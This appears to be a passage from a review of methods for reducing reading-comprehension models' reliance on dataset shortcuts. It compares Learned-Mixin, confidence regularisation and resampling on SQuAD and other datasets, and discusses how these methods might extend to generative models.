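According to Ho and colleagues, InfoBERT (2021) aims to filter out noise by using a measure called mutual information to limit how much information a model takes from the input during fine-tuning. It does not use a bias model or select examples. It had promising results on Adversarial SQuAD. But a cue that helps predict answers in the training data is not noise, so better scores there may reflect greater stability in general rather than less reliance on a particular shortcut.

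### Does reliance on the shortcut fall?

Most of these studies judged a method by its scores on a challenge set or another dataset. Mikula and colleagues also measured a model's reliance on a shortcut directly, by comparing its scores on SQuAD questions that the shortcut solves with its scores on those it doesn't. They trained BERT-base to avoid six shortcuts, one at a time, using Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty, confidence regularisation and a simple baseline called resampling. Resampling divides the training questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, then repeats questions from the smaller group until the two groups are the same size.

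| Method | Reliance on the targeted shortcut | Average change in F1 on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Fell for every shortcut | −0.5 |
| Learned-Mixin | Largest average fall, but inconsistent | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | Inconsistent, sometimes rose | +2.3 |

The three other datasets were AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Learned-Mixin reduced reliance on shortcuts the most on average, but lost between 6 and 21 points on Natural Questions, depending on the shortcut. Confidence regularisation had the best scores on the other datasets, even where it increased reliance on the shortcut. When Mikula and colleagues used it to discourage models from choosing answers close to a question word, average F1 on the three datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut rose by 1.1 points.

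Reduced reliance on a shortcut therefore can't explain these gains. They may come from the teacher, as much of the gain in Wu and colleagues' experiments apparently did, or from other shortcuts that work on several datasets.

Where each method worked best against its target shortcut, reliance on the other shortcuts rose by an average of 0.3 points with confidence regularisation, 0.4 with resampling and 0.6 with Learned-Mixin. These increases are small, and Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of them.

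The results for Learned-Mixin and confidence regularisation may partly reflect the bias models. Clark and colleagues had designed a bias model for each shortcut, but Mikula and colleagues trained a BERT-base from scratch on the questions that each shortcut solves. These bias models often gave their answers probabilities close to 1, so training did little to make the main model answer the same questions correctly. Mikula and colleagues had to scale down the probabilities, and the best scale differed between shortcuts. They tuned both methods only for the shortcut based on the distance between answer and question words, and both did best on other datasets when they targeted that shortcut. Better tuning might have helped with the other shortcuts, but anyone using these methods would face the same problem. Training with either method also took several times as long as ordinary training.

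Other changes reduced reliance on shortcuts more dependably. RoBERTa-large relied on them less than RoBERTa-base, by an average of 1.2 points. Mikula and colleagues compared a model trained on SQuAD with models trained on other datasets. Only the AdversarialQA model relied less than the SQuAD model on every shortcut whose effect was larger than the gap in people's scores.

### Methods untried in reading comprehension

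Ho and colleagues were concerned that reading-comprehension researchers had not adopted methods common in other areas, especially the use of weak models for unknown shortcuts and the selection of hard examples. This was largely true of the work they reviewed. Of the weak-model studies described here, only the one by Sanh and colleagues included a reading-comprehension test, and Ho and colleagues found no use of hard-example selection in the field. Researchers have since used resampling to partly fill the gap in hard-example selection, though it requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

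Success on natural language inference is weak evidence that a method will work on reading comprehension. Product of experts with TinyBERT gained 30 points on the misleading half of HANS but only 1 point on AddSent, a reading comprehension test. An inference model chooses among three labels, and a shortcut often indicates one of them. In span extraction, a shortcut such as shared wording may identify the right sentence but leave many possible answers within it, so the bias model's output is a weaker indication of whether the shortcut solved the question. Multiple choice is closer to inference in this respect, and RACE, which has known cues in its answer options, would be a natural dataset for testing these methods.

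The debiased models were all about the size of BERT-base or smaller and chose from a fixed set of labels or positions. A generative model instead writes its answer one token at a time. In principle, one could combine its probabilities with a bias model's at every token, but the bias model would also have to predict how the answer is worded. Shortcuts that a language model learned in pre-training would be even harder to remove, because a bias model trained on one benchmark would detect only that benchmark's cues.

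Mikula and colleagues measured how much three generative models relied on shortcuts, without trying to debias them. T5-large, which they trained on SQuAD, did better on other datasets than the span-extraction models they trained, but it did not rely less on the shortcuts. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, relied on them only slightly more than people's scores would suggest. T0, which was also trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, relied on them more than models trained on SQuAD alone, so leaving a benchmark out of training does not by itself prevent a model from using its shortcuts.
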